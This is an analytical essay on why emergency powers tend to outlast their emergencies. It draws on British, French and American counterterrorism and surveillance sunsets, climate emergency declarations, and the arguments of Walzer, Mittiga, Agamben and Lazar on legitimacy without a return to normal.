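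The broader danger includes attacks by self-radicalised jihadists, who have killed 122 people in the United States since 2001, by the same newspaper's account. Many of them needed no organisation to direct them, so defeating al-Qaeda could not rule out another such attack. Much of the disagreement about whether the war on terror can end arises because people switch between al-Qaeda as it existed in 2001, an organisation that the United States could destroy, and terrorism, a method that anyone can take up.

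### How Britain and France made temporary powers permanent

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. It banned the Irish Republican Army, let the police hold suspects for up to seven days with a minister's approval, and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, called its powers draconian and unprecedented in peacetime. The act would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it.

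Parliament renewed the Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974, then replaced it with similar temporary acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The IRA restored its ceasefire in 1997, and most of the parties in Northern Ireland reached a peace agreement in April 1998. If the powers had depended only on that conflict, this would have been the natural time to let most of them lapse. But the government argued that Britain would face terrorism from other sources even if the peace lasted. Parliament passed the Terrorism Act 2000, a permanent law that covered violence for any political, religious or ideological cause.

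The change had some benefits. Ministers had already given up the power to exclude people, and under the new act the police needed a judge's approval, rather than a minister's, to hold a suspect for more than 48 hours. But the permanent law did not keep Parliament from quickly adding further powers after September 2001, including the detention of foreign suspects, which the European Court of Human Rights later found disproportionate.

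One part of the 2000 act applied only to Northern Ireland and remained temporary. It expired on 31 July 2007, the day the British army ended its 38-year operation there. An expiry date worked better when the threat was local and people could see that there was peace. Even so, Parliament moved some of these powers into another law, including the power to hold certain trials without a jury, which it has repeatedly extended for two years at a time.

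France went from emergency to permanent law much faster. The government declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, during attacks in and around Paris that killed 130 people. Officials could then search homes and put people under house arrest without a judge's prior approval. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week parliament extended the emergency for six months.

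Hollande's experience shows why few leaders would want to announce an end. The emergency had been in force for eight months and had not prevented the Nice attack, which is some evidence that it offered limited protection. But after the attack, hardly any politician could have defended letting the emergency lapse.

France's emergency ended on 1 November 2017, after six extensions. Two days earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had signed a law that kept modified versions of its main powers for use in normal times. Officials now needed a judge's permission to search a home. They could no longer confine a suspect to a house, but they could forbid him to leave his town and require him to report to the police. These measures were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent. Someone who was under house arrest in 2016 could therefore face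 quite similar restrictions today without any emergency.

### The American surveillance powers that lapsed

When Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, it set sixteen of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006 but kept expiry dates on the other two. One let the FBI demand business records and other items relevant to a terrorism investigation, and the other let it use a single order to monitor a suspect who kept changing phones. A third temporary power, from 2004, allowed surveillance of a foreign "lone wolf" with no known link to a terrorist group. Congress renewed all three repeatedly but let them lapse on 15 March 2020.

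The powers ended even though large majorities in both chambers had voted to keep some form of them. The House voted 278 to 136 on 11 March 2020 to renew them with some changes, and in May the Senate approved its own version by 80 votes to 16. The two chambers had to agree on one text, but they never did. Trump threatened to veto the bill, the Justice Department opposed the Senate's changes, and some Democrats wanted stronger protection for people's internet browsing. House leaders cancelled the final vote on 28 May.

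Distrust of the FBI had made this possible. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general had found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Although the applications relied on a permanent power rather than one due to expire, many Republicans who had usually supported surveillance now feared it, and they joined Democrats who had opposed it for years. Voting for renewal had itself become politically risky for these legislators.

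The lapse was also less risky than it sounds. The FBI could keep using the expired powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline, and for offences that had begun or occurred before then. Some investigations of terrorist groups last many years. The government had never used the lone-wolf power, as far as officials had disclosed, and it kept an older, narrower power to obtain certain business records. Legislators could therefore reject a bad compromise without immediately leaving investigators helpless.

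Six years later, Congress let a much more important power lapse. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The government also collects those foreigners' messages with Americans, which the FBI can search. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme.

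Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress passed short extensions while it argued about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the power until 2029 (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*), but on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill. Trump had meanwhile chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told CNN that the parties had been close to an extension until then (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, *FISA*, 2026).

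The House then rejected another temporary extension by 198 votes to 218. WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* reports that nearly all Democrats and 19 Republicans voted against it. The power lapsed on 12 June 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, so legislators could hardly have thought the country faced no danger. The dispute over Pulte also made it unclear whom voters should blame, since House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed the Democrats and they could blame Trump's choice. Fear of blame is a weaker reason to renew a power when each party can plausibly blame the other.

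Collection continued after the statute lapsed. A special court approves the programme's rules once a year, and its March 2026 approval remains valid until 17 March 2027 even without the statute. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day. According to *Banner and Backbone*, Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he wanted a quick renewal in case companies began to refuse. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) described the power as still lapsed on 4 December, with no settled plan to renew it. Without renewal, collection could end when the court's approval expires in March.

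Glenn Gerstell, the former top lawyer at the National Security Agency, told KIOS that the lapse was not a "horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could reduce to zero. If legislators adopted that standard, no sunset clause could end a useful power against a continuing threat. That standard also leaves out the risk that officials will misuse the power, which was the main concern of opponents of renewal.

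That concern often depends on who is in office. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) notes that Trump opposed section 702 under Joe Biden and now considers it crucial. Himes urged Republicans to renew it before Democrats took control of Congress in January, because the new Congress would write a very different law. The lapse has given supporters of a warrant requirement more bargaining power, since the government now needs their votes to get its full authority back, but they may still fail.

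Sunset clauses can therefore work while a threat continues. They did so in 2020 and 2026, when enough legislators distrusted the officials who held the power and a lapse would not immediately stop the work. Congress only had to fail to agree on a renewal, not to agree that the danger had passed. The 2001 AUMF has no expiry date, so a similar failure to agree leaves it in force.

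## Is climate change an emergency in the same sense?

When a parliament declares a climate emergency, it states that the problem is urgent but usually gives nobody new powers. By contrast, a declaration under the National Emergencies Act activates powers in other laws. A statement of urgency can stand for decades without threatening anyone's rights, so the worry about permanent emergencies applies mainly to declarations that activate powers.

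### Declarations that confer no powers

The campaign site Climate Emergency Declaration counts 2,366 jurisdictions in 40 countries that have declared a climate emergency, with a combined population of more than a billion. Most are local councils. The first to declare one was Darebin, Australia, in December 2016. Albert (2022), in *Climate emergency and securitization politics*, put the total at 2,252 by August 2022, so it has grown by only about 5% since then. Quartz points out that these governments share no definition of a climate emergency.

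The British House of Commons declared an "environment and climate emergency" on 1 May 2019. RNZ's *UK Parliament declares climate change emergency* (2019) explains that the motion expressed the will of the Commons but did not legally compel the government to act. Michael Gove, the environment secretary, agreed that there was an emergency but did not support declaring one, and the motion passed without a vote. The motion did not invoke the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which gives British ministers emergency powers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Environment and Climate Change Debate* (2019), it asked the government to aim for net zero emissions before 2050 under an ordinary statute, the Climate Change Act 2008. Net zero means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as people emit.

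The European Parliament also declared a climate emergency on 28 November 2019, by 429 votes to 225 with 19 abstentions. Peter Liese, a German member, said that action was urgent but that there was no state of emergency to declare. The Greens/EFA group wanted stronger action and complained in *Climate emergency declaration must lead concrete actions* (2019) that the text proposed no measures to limit warming.

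Declarations like these can still influence policy. The studies that Albert reviews found that they sometimes prepared the way for concrete measures, but the resulting plans were mostly incremental. Researchers quoted in the University of Sheffield's *Climate emergencies* had found no evidence by 2021 that governments were using climate emergencies to justify new forms of state control. This is reassuring about the declarations so far, but weak evidence about what would happen if a government declared a climate emergency that gave it real powers.

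### The campaign for an American climate emergency

American campaigners wanted the other kind of declaration. In February 2022 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, published *The Climate President's Emergency Powers* (2022), which proposed five actions that President Joe Biden could take under three laws:

- **The National Emergencies Act.** A declaration would have let Biden restrict exports of crude oil for up to a year at a time, suspend offshore drilling leases and use IEEPA against foreign trade and investment in fossil fuels.
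- **The Defense Production Act.** Biden could have directed money and government orders to factories making equipment for renewable energy.
- **The Stafford Act.** This law funds disaster relief, and the group wanted the government to use it to build local renewable power in vulnerable communities.

Donald Trump had used his border emergency to divert military construction money to a wall. The Center for Progressive Reform suggested that Biden might have diverted such money to wind farms, solar farms or transmission lines.

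These powers would have reduced the supply of fossil fuels and increased the supply of alternatives, but none of them would have let Biden tax carbon or replace the boilers in people's homes. Some of them also didn't require a climate emergency. In June 2022 Biden used the Defense Production Act to support American production of solar parts and heat pumps without declaring one. The same day, he used a tariff law to declare a much narrower emergency over electricity supply, which let him exempt some imported solar panels from new duties for up to 24 months.

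A climate emergency appealed to campaigners mainly because Biden could declare it alone. When the Congressional Progressive Caucus joined the campaign in March 2022, Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity said that he could act "without Congress and without Joe Manchin" (Common Dreams, 2022). Manchin was the Democratic senator whose vote Biden needed for climate legislation. As with Trump's border emergency, the reason for avoiding Congress was the lack of a majority. It was not speed, since Congress had had decades to act. The law professor Mark Nevitt opens an article on the subject with Harry Truman's view that a president must use his powers when Congress fails to act in a crisis. The reason for Congress's failure may not matter on that view, but a president who accepts that view can treat any lost vote on a serious problem as grounds for an emergency.

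On 20 July 2022, Biden visited a closed coal plant in Massachusetts and promised more money for climate resilience. He called climate change an emergency but did not legally declare one. Su replied that calling it an emergency and declaring one were "totally different things", according to Common Dreams (2022).

Biden never fully explained why he stopped there, but the timing suggests some reasons. Manchin had just backed out of talks on a climate bill, and a declaration might have ended any chance of winning him back. A week later Manchin agreed to what became the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. Petrol prices had recently reached a record, which made limits on drilling hard to defend. Three weeks before Biden's decision, the Supreme Court had narrowed the government's power to regulate power station emissions, so his lawyers had reason to expect a hostile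 hearing.

### The energy emergency of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency under the same act the climate campaigners had wanted Biden to use. He blamed high prices on inadequate supply and told agencies to use any lawful emergency authority to speed up energy projects. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, his definition of energy included coal, oil, gas and nuclear power but not wind, solar or electricity storage.

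The Interior Department then created faster environmental reviews, which it has used for uranium mining, oil transport and coal. The Energy Department ordered power plants to stay open past their planned closing dates, using a section of the Federal Power Act that allows orders of up to 90 days. It did not need Trump's declaration to do this, but cited it among its reasons. The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. The department issued an order eight days before that date and renewed it in August and November. The first order had a net cost of $53 million. By the end of the year, similar orders covered parts of six power stations.

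The 90-day limit is a short sunset clause, but it has restrained the department very little. In the first Campbell order, the department cited a shortage expected that summer. In the second, it said the emergency conditions were likely to continue "in subsequent years", partly because AI data centres would need so much electricity. When officials describe the danger as growing demand, it continues after the summer is over.

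Critics also denied that there was an emergency. A blog at Columbia Law School cited government research that contradicted Trump's findings, and noted that fossil fuel production had reached record levels under Biden. In *Trump Invokes Authoritarian Powers on Day One to Gut Environmental Protections* (2025), the Center for Biological Diversity condemned Trump's use of emergency powers, though it had urged Biden to use such powers three years earlier. The group could fairly reply that the evidence for dangerous warming is much better than the evidence for an energy shortage, but the National Emergencies Act requires no evidence of either. During Trump's first term, an analyst at the Center for Progressive Reform had warned that if courts upheld his emergency powers, some people might think it fair to use them on climate change.

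In January 2026 Trump renewed the energy emergency for another year because, according to the Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026), the country still needs a "reliable, diversified, and affordable supply of energy". Every country always needs that, and the notice doesn't specify a price or quantity that would count as enough.

If Biden had declared a climate emergency, Trump would almost certainly have revoked it on the day he declared his own. An emergency that depends on one person's signature is poorly suited to a task that will take several presidencies. Congress can reverse ordinary laws too, and in early July 2025 it ended many of the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits. But that required a vote of both houses, and the bill passed each by a very narrow margin.

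### When would a climate emergency end?

An end condition is easier to set for a climate emergency than for a terrorism emergency. Scientists can measure emissions, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and the average temperature of the planet, but a government cannot count the people secretly planning attacks. A legislature could therefore write an end condition that anyone could check, such as a deadline year, net zero emissions or a return to a lower temperature.

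Campaigners most often cite 2030 as the deadline. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace it to a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC estimated that, at the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels between 2030 and 2052. The earlier date was 12 years away, and headlines turned this into "12 years" to prevent catastrophe.

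A deadline for action is a poor condition for ending an emergency because the danger does not end when the deadline passes. If governments have failed to cut emissions by 2030, the problem will be worse than when they declared the emergency. The date can also move because, as Asayama and colleagues explain, cutting emissions slows the countdown to 1.5°C, and reaching net zero would stop it. Governments can also redefine the deadline by allowing warming above 1.5°C, provided temperatures later come back down.

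Net zero is a better end point for the emergency, because it describes a change in the cause of the danger. When global carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, scientists expect warming to roughly stop. But the warming would not reverse for a very long time, because much of the carbon dioxide already in the air stays there for centuries. No country can end the warming alone. Britain produces less than 1% of global emissions, so it could reach net zero while the danger to its own people was still growing.

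The last candidate is a return to a lower temperature, which would require people to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. Warming is roughly proportional to the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have added to the air, at about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. If removal works about as well in reverse, then lowering the temperature by *D* degrees, while removing a net *R* billion tonnes a year, takes:

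Years = *D* / (0.00045 × *R*)

Suppose warming peaks at 1.7°C when the world reaches net zero in 2050, and the emergency ends when it falls back to 1.5°C. Removing 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about a quarter of what the world now emits, would end the emergency in 44 years. Removing 5 billion tonnes a year would take 89. Both figures assume that removal starts at full speed in 2050, which is very optimistic.

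| End condition | When it would occur | Length of an emergency declared in 2019 | State of the danger at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline year | 2030 | 11 years | Possibly worse than at the start |
| Global net zero | 2050, if governments succeed | 31 years | No longer growing much, but still present |
| Return to 1.5°C | 2094 to 2139 in the example | 75 to 120 years | Smaller, but seas still rising |

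Even the last of these would not undo changes to oceans and ice sheets, which are irreversible for centuries to millennia according to the scientific consensus Maloy cites in *Beyond Crisis and Emergency*.

A climate emergency can have a recognisable end, but a government would have to wait decades for a meaningful one. Someone who was 18 when the Commons declared its emergency will be 49 in 2050. If the emergency had conferred real powers, that person would have spent most of their working life under them, and it would be odd to call the powers temporary. Emergency powers stay temporary only if their end is observable and comes soon enough that people still regard the powers as an exception.

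Maloy argues that climate change is not really an emergency, because an emergency begins suddenly and calls for quick action to limit the damage. Today's emissions will do most of their harm decades from now, and much of today's harm comes from the emissions of earlier generations. He doesn't think it is a crisis either, because a crisis has a turning point. He calls it a political "epic", a long struggle that develops gradually and may have no decisive end. His main historical example of an epic is the Cold War.

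One objection is that the climate may have tipping points, beyond which a change such as the melting of an ice sheet speeds up or becomes irreversible. Maloy replies that estimates of how long the effects would take range from a decade or two to more than a century, so a government cannot use tipping points to decide when to act. This reply is only partly convincing, because not knowing where a dangerous threshold lies is a reason to cut emissions sooner. But it is a poor reason for temporary powers, because the threshold would still be there when they expired.

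### Hulme's case and the replies

The best-known case against declaring a climate emergency is *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), by Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge. He accepts that climate change is a serious danger. His main objection is that an emergency reduces politics to a single target, reaching net-zero emissions by a set date. Emissions are a proxy for global temperature, which is a proxy for local weather, which is a proxy for how well people live. A policy can therefore meet the target and still leave many people worse off. Hulme would rather pursue the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals together, so that people can argue openly about the trade-offs.

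Hulme also argues that once a government declares a climate emergency, "it is hard to see how it can be undeclared", because the only result that would justify ending it is meeting carbon targets decades away. In 2025, however, some British councils turned against their declarations, and Durham County Council rescinded its own in July, two months after Reform UK, a party opposed to net zero, won control. Hulme was right that no change in the climate would end the emergency, but a newly elected council could still withdraw the declaration.

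Hulme also co-wrote *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, which warns that governments facing a deadline may try to buy time with solar geoengineering. This means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. It could stop warming quickly, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so people would have to keep doing it until they had removed enough of the gas, or indefinitely if they never did.

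A public affairs professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison replied to Hulme in Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Emergency Hazard*. The professor doubted that any society could think only about emissions for decades, because recessions, wars and epidemics would keep interrupting. The professor saw a greater risk that governments would continue as they had for the previous thirty years, adopting many policies and committing to few of them. By 2050 they might then have to make rushed decisions about mass resettlement or blocking sunlight, with little democratic debate. This is a good reply to the claim that emergencies crowd out everything else, and it shows that avoiding emergency powers now may increase the temptation to use harsher ones later. But the professor does not explain how an emergency lasting thirty years would end.

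Albert offers a more ambitious defence. He calls the critics "one-sided" because they see emergencies as something governments impose, when mass movements can also use them to demand change and widen participation, for example through citizens' assemblies. But he acknowledges that a climate programme would have to last for decades in divided countries, and he thinks its supporters might feel pressure to weaken elections if their opponents were likely to win and cancel it. He also cites two supporters of climate mobilisation, Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf, who admit that nobody could guarantee a return to normal democracy afterwards. Others, including the political theorist Mittiga, have asked whether climate danger could justify authoritarian measures.

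The dispute is partly about whether ordinary politics can cut emissions fast enough. If it can, there is little reason to accept the risks that Albert describes. Britain's Climate Change Act is one of the best tests of this.

### Governing a long danger by ordinary law

Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 with almost no opposition. The act originally required the government to cut emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050. In June 2019, eight weeks after the Commons declared a climate emergency, Parliament used a power in the act to raise the target to net zero. The most important change MPs had called for in the emergency motion was therefore made through ordinary law.

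The act divides the long task into five-year carbon budgets, each of which limits the country's total emissions. Ministers must set each budget about twelve years before it begins, which gives businesses time to plan and makes it harder for a government to leave all the difficult cuts to its successors. The independent Climate Change Committee advises on the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers must respond to its reports and publish their plans for meeting the budgets.

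The duty to set budgets has no expiry date. That is less troubling than a permanent emergency, because the act mostly imposes duties on ministers and gives them few powers over anyone else. To ban petrol cars or close coal plants, they need authority from other laws, and Parliament can examine each measure separately. The government also never has to claim that the danger will soon pass.

Results have been fairly good. Britain met its first three budgets, which ran to 2022, although the 2008 financial crisis helped it meet the early ones. Its last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024, and emissions that year were about half their 1990 level. The High Court has enforced the duty to plan. It found the government's climate plans unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024, and ministers had to produce new ones.

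But Britain took 34 years to halve its emissions, an average cut of about 2% a year. Albert cites an estimate that rich countries would need to cut emissions by 10 to 15% a year to do their fair share towards limiting warming to 1.5°C. That estimate depends on a demanding view of what rich countries owe, but even a much lower figure would be well above Britain's average. Much of Britain's progress also came from changing how companies generate electricity, which most households hardly noticed, while more of the next cuts have to come from heating and transport, where changes will be more noticeable.

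The Climate Change Act is still in force, but the main parties no longer agree on it. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal it, although a Conservative government had adopted the net zero target six years earlier. Reform UK also wants to abandon the target. A new majority could repeal the act like any other statute, and the Climate Change Committee could not stop it, but the government would have to pass a bill through both Houses and defend it in public.

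## Can emergency power be legitimate when there is no normal state to return to?

Britain can govern by its climate law for decades because the law mostly imposes duties on ministers. A government that wants exceptional powers for that long needs a stronger justification, and the usual justification for such powers depends on a promise to give them up.

### The restoration argument

Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The law of the exception*, describe the purpose of emergency powers as conservative. In the Roman model they start from, a dictator's orders lost their effect when he stepped down, and the earlier legal order resumed. The case for giving anyone such powers has four premises:

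1. The existing constitutional order is worth preserving.
2. A danger threatens it, and the government cannot meet the danger with its ordinary powers.
3. Exceptional powers can meet the danger.
4. Once they have done so, the government gives them up and the old order resumes.

If all four premises are true, a short departure from the constitution is justified as necessary to preserve it. When the threat continues, the fourth premise fails and the argument counts against the powers, because a government that suspends the constitution indefinitely in order to save it has replaced it.

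How much this matters depends on what counts as a return. Rossiter admitted that no constitutional government had ever gone back completely, so if the fourth premise required a complete return, no emergency power would ever have been legitimate. A more plausible version requires only that elections, courts and the usual limits on officials resume, even if some laws have changed. But a government that never gives up its exceptional powers fails this version too.

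The government could reply that a power can preserve the constitution even if it is permanent. A standing army does this, and few people think an army is legitimate only if the country plans to disband it. The reply is sound, but by making it the government abandons the restoration argument. It then has to show that the power is worth having as a permanent institution, including in normal times.

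### Walzer's permanent emergency

The American philosopher Michael Walzer wrote about war rather than domestic powers, but he considered what happens to an exception when the emergency that justified it does not end. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) holds that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in what he calls a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind.

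Walzer's main example is Britain between the summers of 1940 and 1942. A Nazi victory would have been immeasurably awful, and it looked likely. Bombers were the only weapon Britain could use to strike Germany, and of those that attacked their targets, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. In practice, Britain could either bomb cities or not attack at all. He thinks leaders in that position could decide to bomb cities but would still be guilty of killing innocent people.

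People could tell at the time that that emergency had ended. In July 1942 Churchill said that Russian resistance and America's entry into the war had opened other ways of winning. Yet the bombing grew heavier. It killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them after the emergency had passed, and Walzer finds no moral reason for those later deaths. The atomic bomb has a similar history. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build it feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they discovered that German scientists had made little progress, but the programme continued, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan.

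Walzer writes that with nuclear deterrence, "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition". A country with no bomb has no defence against an enemy that is willing to use one, so its independence is always at risk. It can protect itself only by threatening to kill millions of civilians in return. Walzer thinks it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do, at least if the threat is sincere. People would be appalled by a state that deterred murder by threatening to kill murderers' families, even if nobody was ever killed. But he thinks the nuclear threat is defensible because the alternatives, nuclear war or submission to a nuclear power, are much worse. This justification rests on a choice between evils, so it does not depend on any return to normal.

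Walzer does not want anyone to be comfortable with nuclear deterrence. The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey compared it to making drivers careful by tying babies to the front bumpers of their cars. Walzer replies that the babies would suffer, whereas the hostages of deterrence lead normal lives and hardly notice the threat. He thinks this is why the policy has been so easy to keep.

Ramsey also tried to justify deterrence by proposing that a country aim only at military targets and rely on the enormous number of civilians who would die as a side effect to deter its enemy. Walzer objects that a government cannot treat deaths as a side effect when its strategy depends on them. Stretching the rules of war to cover such a plan would also discredit them in ordinary wars, where they still work. He would rather people admitted that the threat is immoral, because admitting it gives them a reason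 to look for something better. Supreme emergency is "never a stable position", he writes, and governments have a duty to seize opportunities to escape it, even at some risk.

America's Catholic bishops reached a similar position in 1983. Sagan recalls in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* that they accepted deterrence only as a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament.

A duty to look for a way out is probably the best proposed substitute for restoring the normal state, because a government can act on it even if nobody knows when the danger will end. It also rules out the zero-risk standard that Glenn Gerstell applied to section 702.

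But the duty is hard to enforce. Walzer does not say what the alternatives to deterrence would look like, or who should judge whether an opportunity is good enough. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* remarks that the arrangement Walzer reluctantly approved seemed destined to last indefinitely. The collapse of the Soviet Union was about as good an opportunity as anyone could have expected. The United States and Russia used it to cut their arsenals, but both continued to rely on nuclear deterrence.

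Critics also object that a permanent exception abolishes the rule. The philosopher Nathan Colaner points out that even a temporary exemption seems to leave just war theory with contradictory advice: nobody may ever target civilians, and in some circumstances a government may. If those circumstances last two years, the exemption can still be called a rare exception to a firm rule, but if they last as long as nuclear weapons do, no nuclear power will ever have to obey the rule against threatening civilians.

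The argument is weakest on imminence. Britain's exception lasted only two years because defeat was imminent only for that long. A nuclear attack has been possible every day since the Soviet Union acquired the bomb, but on nearly all of those days nobody was about to launch one. If a standing possibility counts as imminent, the test excludes very little. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether enemies could also invoke the exception. Under deterrence they obviously could, and each side's threat then becomes the other side's emergency. Walzer concedes something like this when he says that each new nuclear stand-off is justified, or not, in the same way as the first.

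Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer's exemption as "tightly cabined". That is a fair description of its scope. Walzer excuses only the threat to use nuclear weapons, insists that using them would be unacceptable, and holds countries to the full rules in every conventional war. But where the exemption applies, nobody has had to follow the usual rule for more than seventy years, and it is hard to see how a narrow scope makes up for the lack of a time limit.

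### Mittiga's argument from safety

Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, distinguishes two levels of government legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, which includes ensuring access to food and water, providing disaster relief and defending against attack. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways that people find acceptable. Today that usually means respecting democracy and individual rights, but in other centuries it meant that rulers had the right ancestry or religion.

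In normal times a government can keep people safe while respecting rights and democratic procedures. In a grave emergency these aims may conflict, and Mittiga argues that safety must then come first, because nobody can enjoy rights or democracy without a minimum of security. Climate change threatens that minimum. So if rights or democratic procedures prevent a government from dealing with it, suspending them may be legitimate, and may even be necessary for the government to remain legitimate.

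For example, Mittiga writes, a government could restrict meat, censor climate denial, or bar people with ties to polluting industries from public office. It could also set up a body with the power to overturn referendums that rejected carbon taxes. He says he means this as a warning, not a recommendation, and that people who dislike the prospect should work to prevent the emergency while ordinary politics can still do so.

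He also requires that the measures be necessary and proportionate and have a reasonable chance of success. When Chileans protested against a rise in metro fares in October 2019, the government put soldiers on the streets and imposed curfews, claiming that the protests threatened security. Mittiga thinks this was illegitimate because the government was the main source of the danger and had peaceful ways to reduce it.

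One of his limits, a transparent standard for deciding when a threat has begun and when it has passed, creates a problem for his own case. He criticises the United States for keeping an emergency in force since 2001 against something as amorphous as terrorism. But any meaningful end condition for a climate emergency is decades away, so authoritarian measures could formally meet his standard and still last until 2050 or beyond.

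His idea of safety makes this worse. He argues that to be legitimate, a government must also be able to keep protecting its citizens, including from threats that nobody has yet identified. Because there will always be such threats, an argument that begins with a particular danger could support exceptional power indefinitely, unless the test of necessity is applied very strictly.

Mittiga partly accepts that there may be no return. He expects a long climate crisis to change people's standards permanently, and imagines a "Supreme Court of Climate Experts" that could strike down laws. Future citizens might well approve of such a court, but a government cannot use their later approval to justify it now. Slate's paradox also applies, because if the government's measures worked, those citizens would never see the disaster that was supposed to justify them.

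The published replies mostly dispute the claim of necessity. Mittiga sets aside whether authoritarian governments handle climate change better, treating it as an empirical question. But the question matters under his own limits, because a measure that would not work cannot be necessary. *Can autocracy handle climate change* (2024) describes a notable gap in research on climate politics under authoritarian governments, so there is little evidence to support such a drastic step.

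In the Journal of Democracy, the political theorist Nomi Lazar and her co-author Wallace accepted that climate disasters weaken democratic legitimacy but held that "authoritarianism is not the answer". *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), a response to them, agrees and adds that regime type is not the main constraint on climate policy, because companies and officials who profit from carbon can capture policy in dictatorships and democracies alike. If so, suspending elections would leave the main obstacle in place and remove one way to overcome it.

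ZNetwork's *Eco-authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* accepts Mittiga's terms but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that Western states' climate policies have failed because those states are not properly democratic, and that they need more democracy. That may be true where lobbying blocked policy, but it fits some of Mittiga's cases badly. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax, and mass protests in France defeated a rise in fuel tax.

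A libertarian reply, FEE's *‘Authoritarianism’ May Be Necessary to Fight Climate Change, Cambridge Study Argues* (2022), holds that no genuine threat requires any infringement of civil liberties. This goes too far, since even a short quarantine infringes somebody's liberty. These replies don't refute Mittiga's claim that safety can sometimes come first, but he has not shown that climate change is such a case.

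### Has the exception become normal?

Mittiga's reasoning and the restoration argument both rely on the assumption that emergencies depart from a normal condition. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben denies that this is still true. In *State of Exception*, he argues that governments now rule mainly by suspending ordinary law, which began as a temporary device. Poole (2008) explains that Agamben's work begins as a kind of commentary on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. *Legalizing Lawlessness* (2006), a review of *State of Exception*, notes that Agamben traces the modern state of exception to the French Revolution.

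One of Agamben's examples is the decree by which the Nazi government suspended basic rights in February 1933. The government never repealed it, so in law the whole regime was an emergency that lasted twelve years. Another example is the detention of prisoners at Guantánamo. The American philosopher Judith Butler, quoted in Azure (2007), also saw Guantánamo as turning a present circumstance into "a reality indefinitely extended into the future". Agamben thinks the legal order itself depends on the exception, so he concludes that nobody can simply push it back within its old limits, and he does not call for a return to them.

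Agamben is right that normalisation is common. Britain and France both moved temporary counterterrorism powers into permanent law. But most of those powers, like the American ones, came from statutes. People could challenge them in court, and legislatures could amend them or let them lapse, as Congress did in 2020. A theory that treats all of this as the exception does little to distinguish France in 2017 from Tunisia after its president suspended parliament, a distinction that matters to people who live under such powers.

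Agamben's theory can also mislead. In February 2020 he wrote that the Italian government's first measures against COVID-19 were a response to an invented epidemic, which had replaced terrorism as a pretext for exceptional powers. The epidemic was real, and the government let its state of emergency end on 31 March 2022. This shows that governments can still end an emergency, though one case does not refute a theory about a general trend.

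In the first chapter of Gerstle and Isaac's (2020) edited collection on states of exception in American history, Lazar rejects the sharp division between normal and exceptional times that Schmitt made famous. In her view, governments always have to care about order and safety as well as justice and rights. An emergency changes the facts, and therefore what those values require, but all of them still apply. Health officials may confine a patient with infectious tuberculosis in ordinary times for much the same reason that they may close a city's schools in an epidemic.

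If Lazar is right, a government with no normal state to return to can still have legitimate powers, but it must justify each of them as it would any other serious restriction, and keep doing so for as long as the power lasts. Duration is then one important consideration among several. Ten years under house arrest is a far greater harm than ten days. A government that has had ten years also knows more about the danger and can no longer claim it had no time to pass a proper law. The European Court of Human Rights has similarly suggested that the length of an emergency might affect whether a measure is proportionate.

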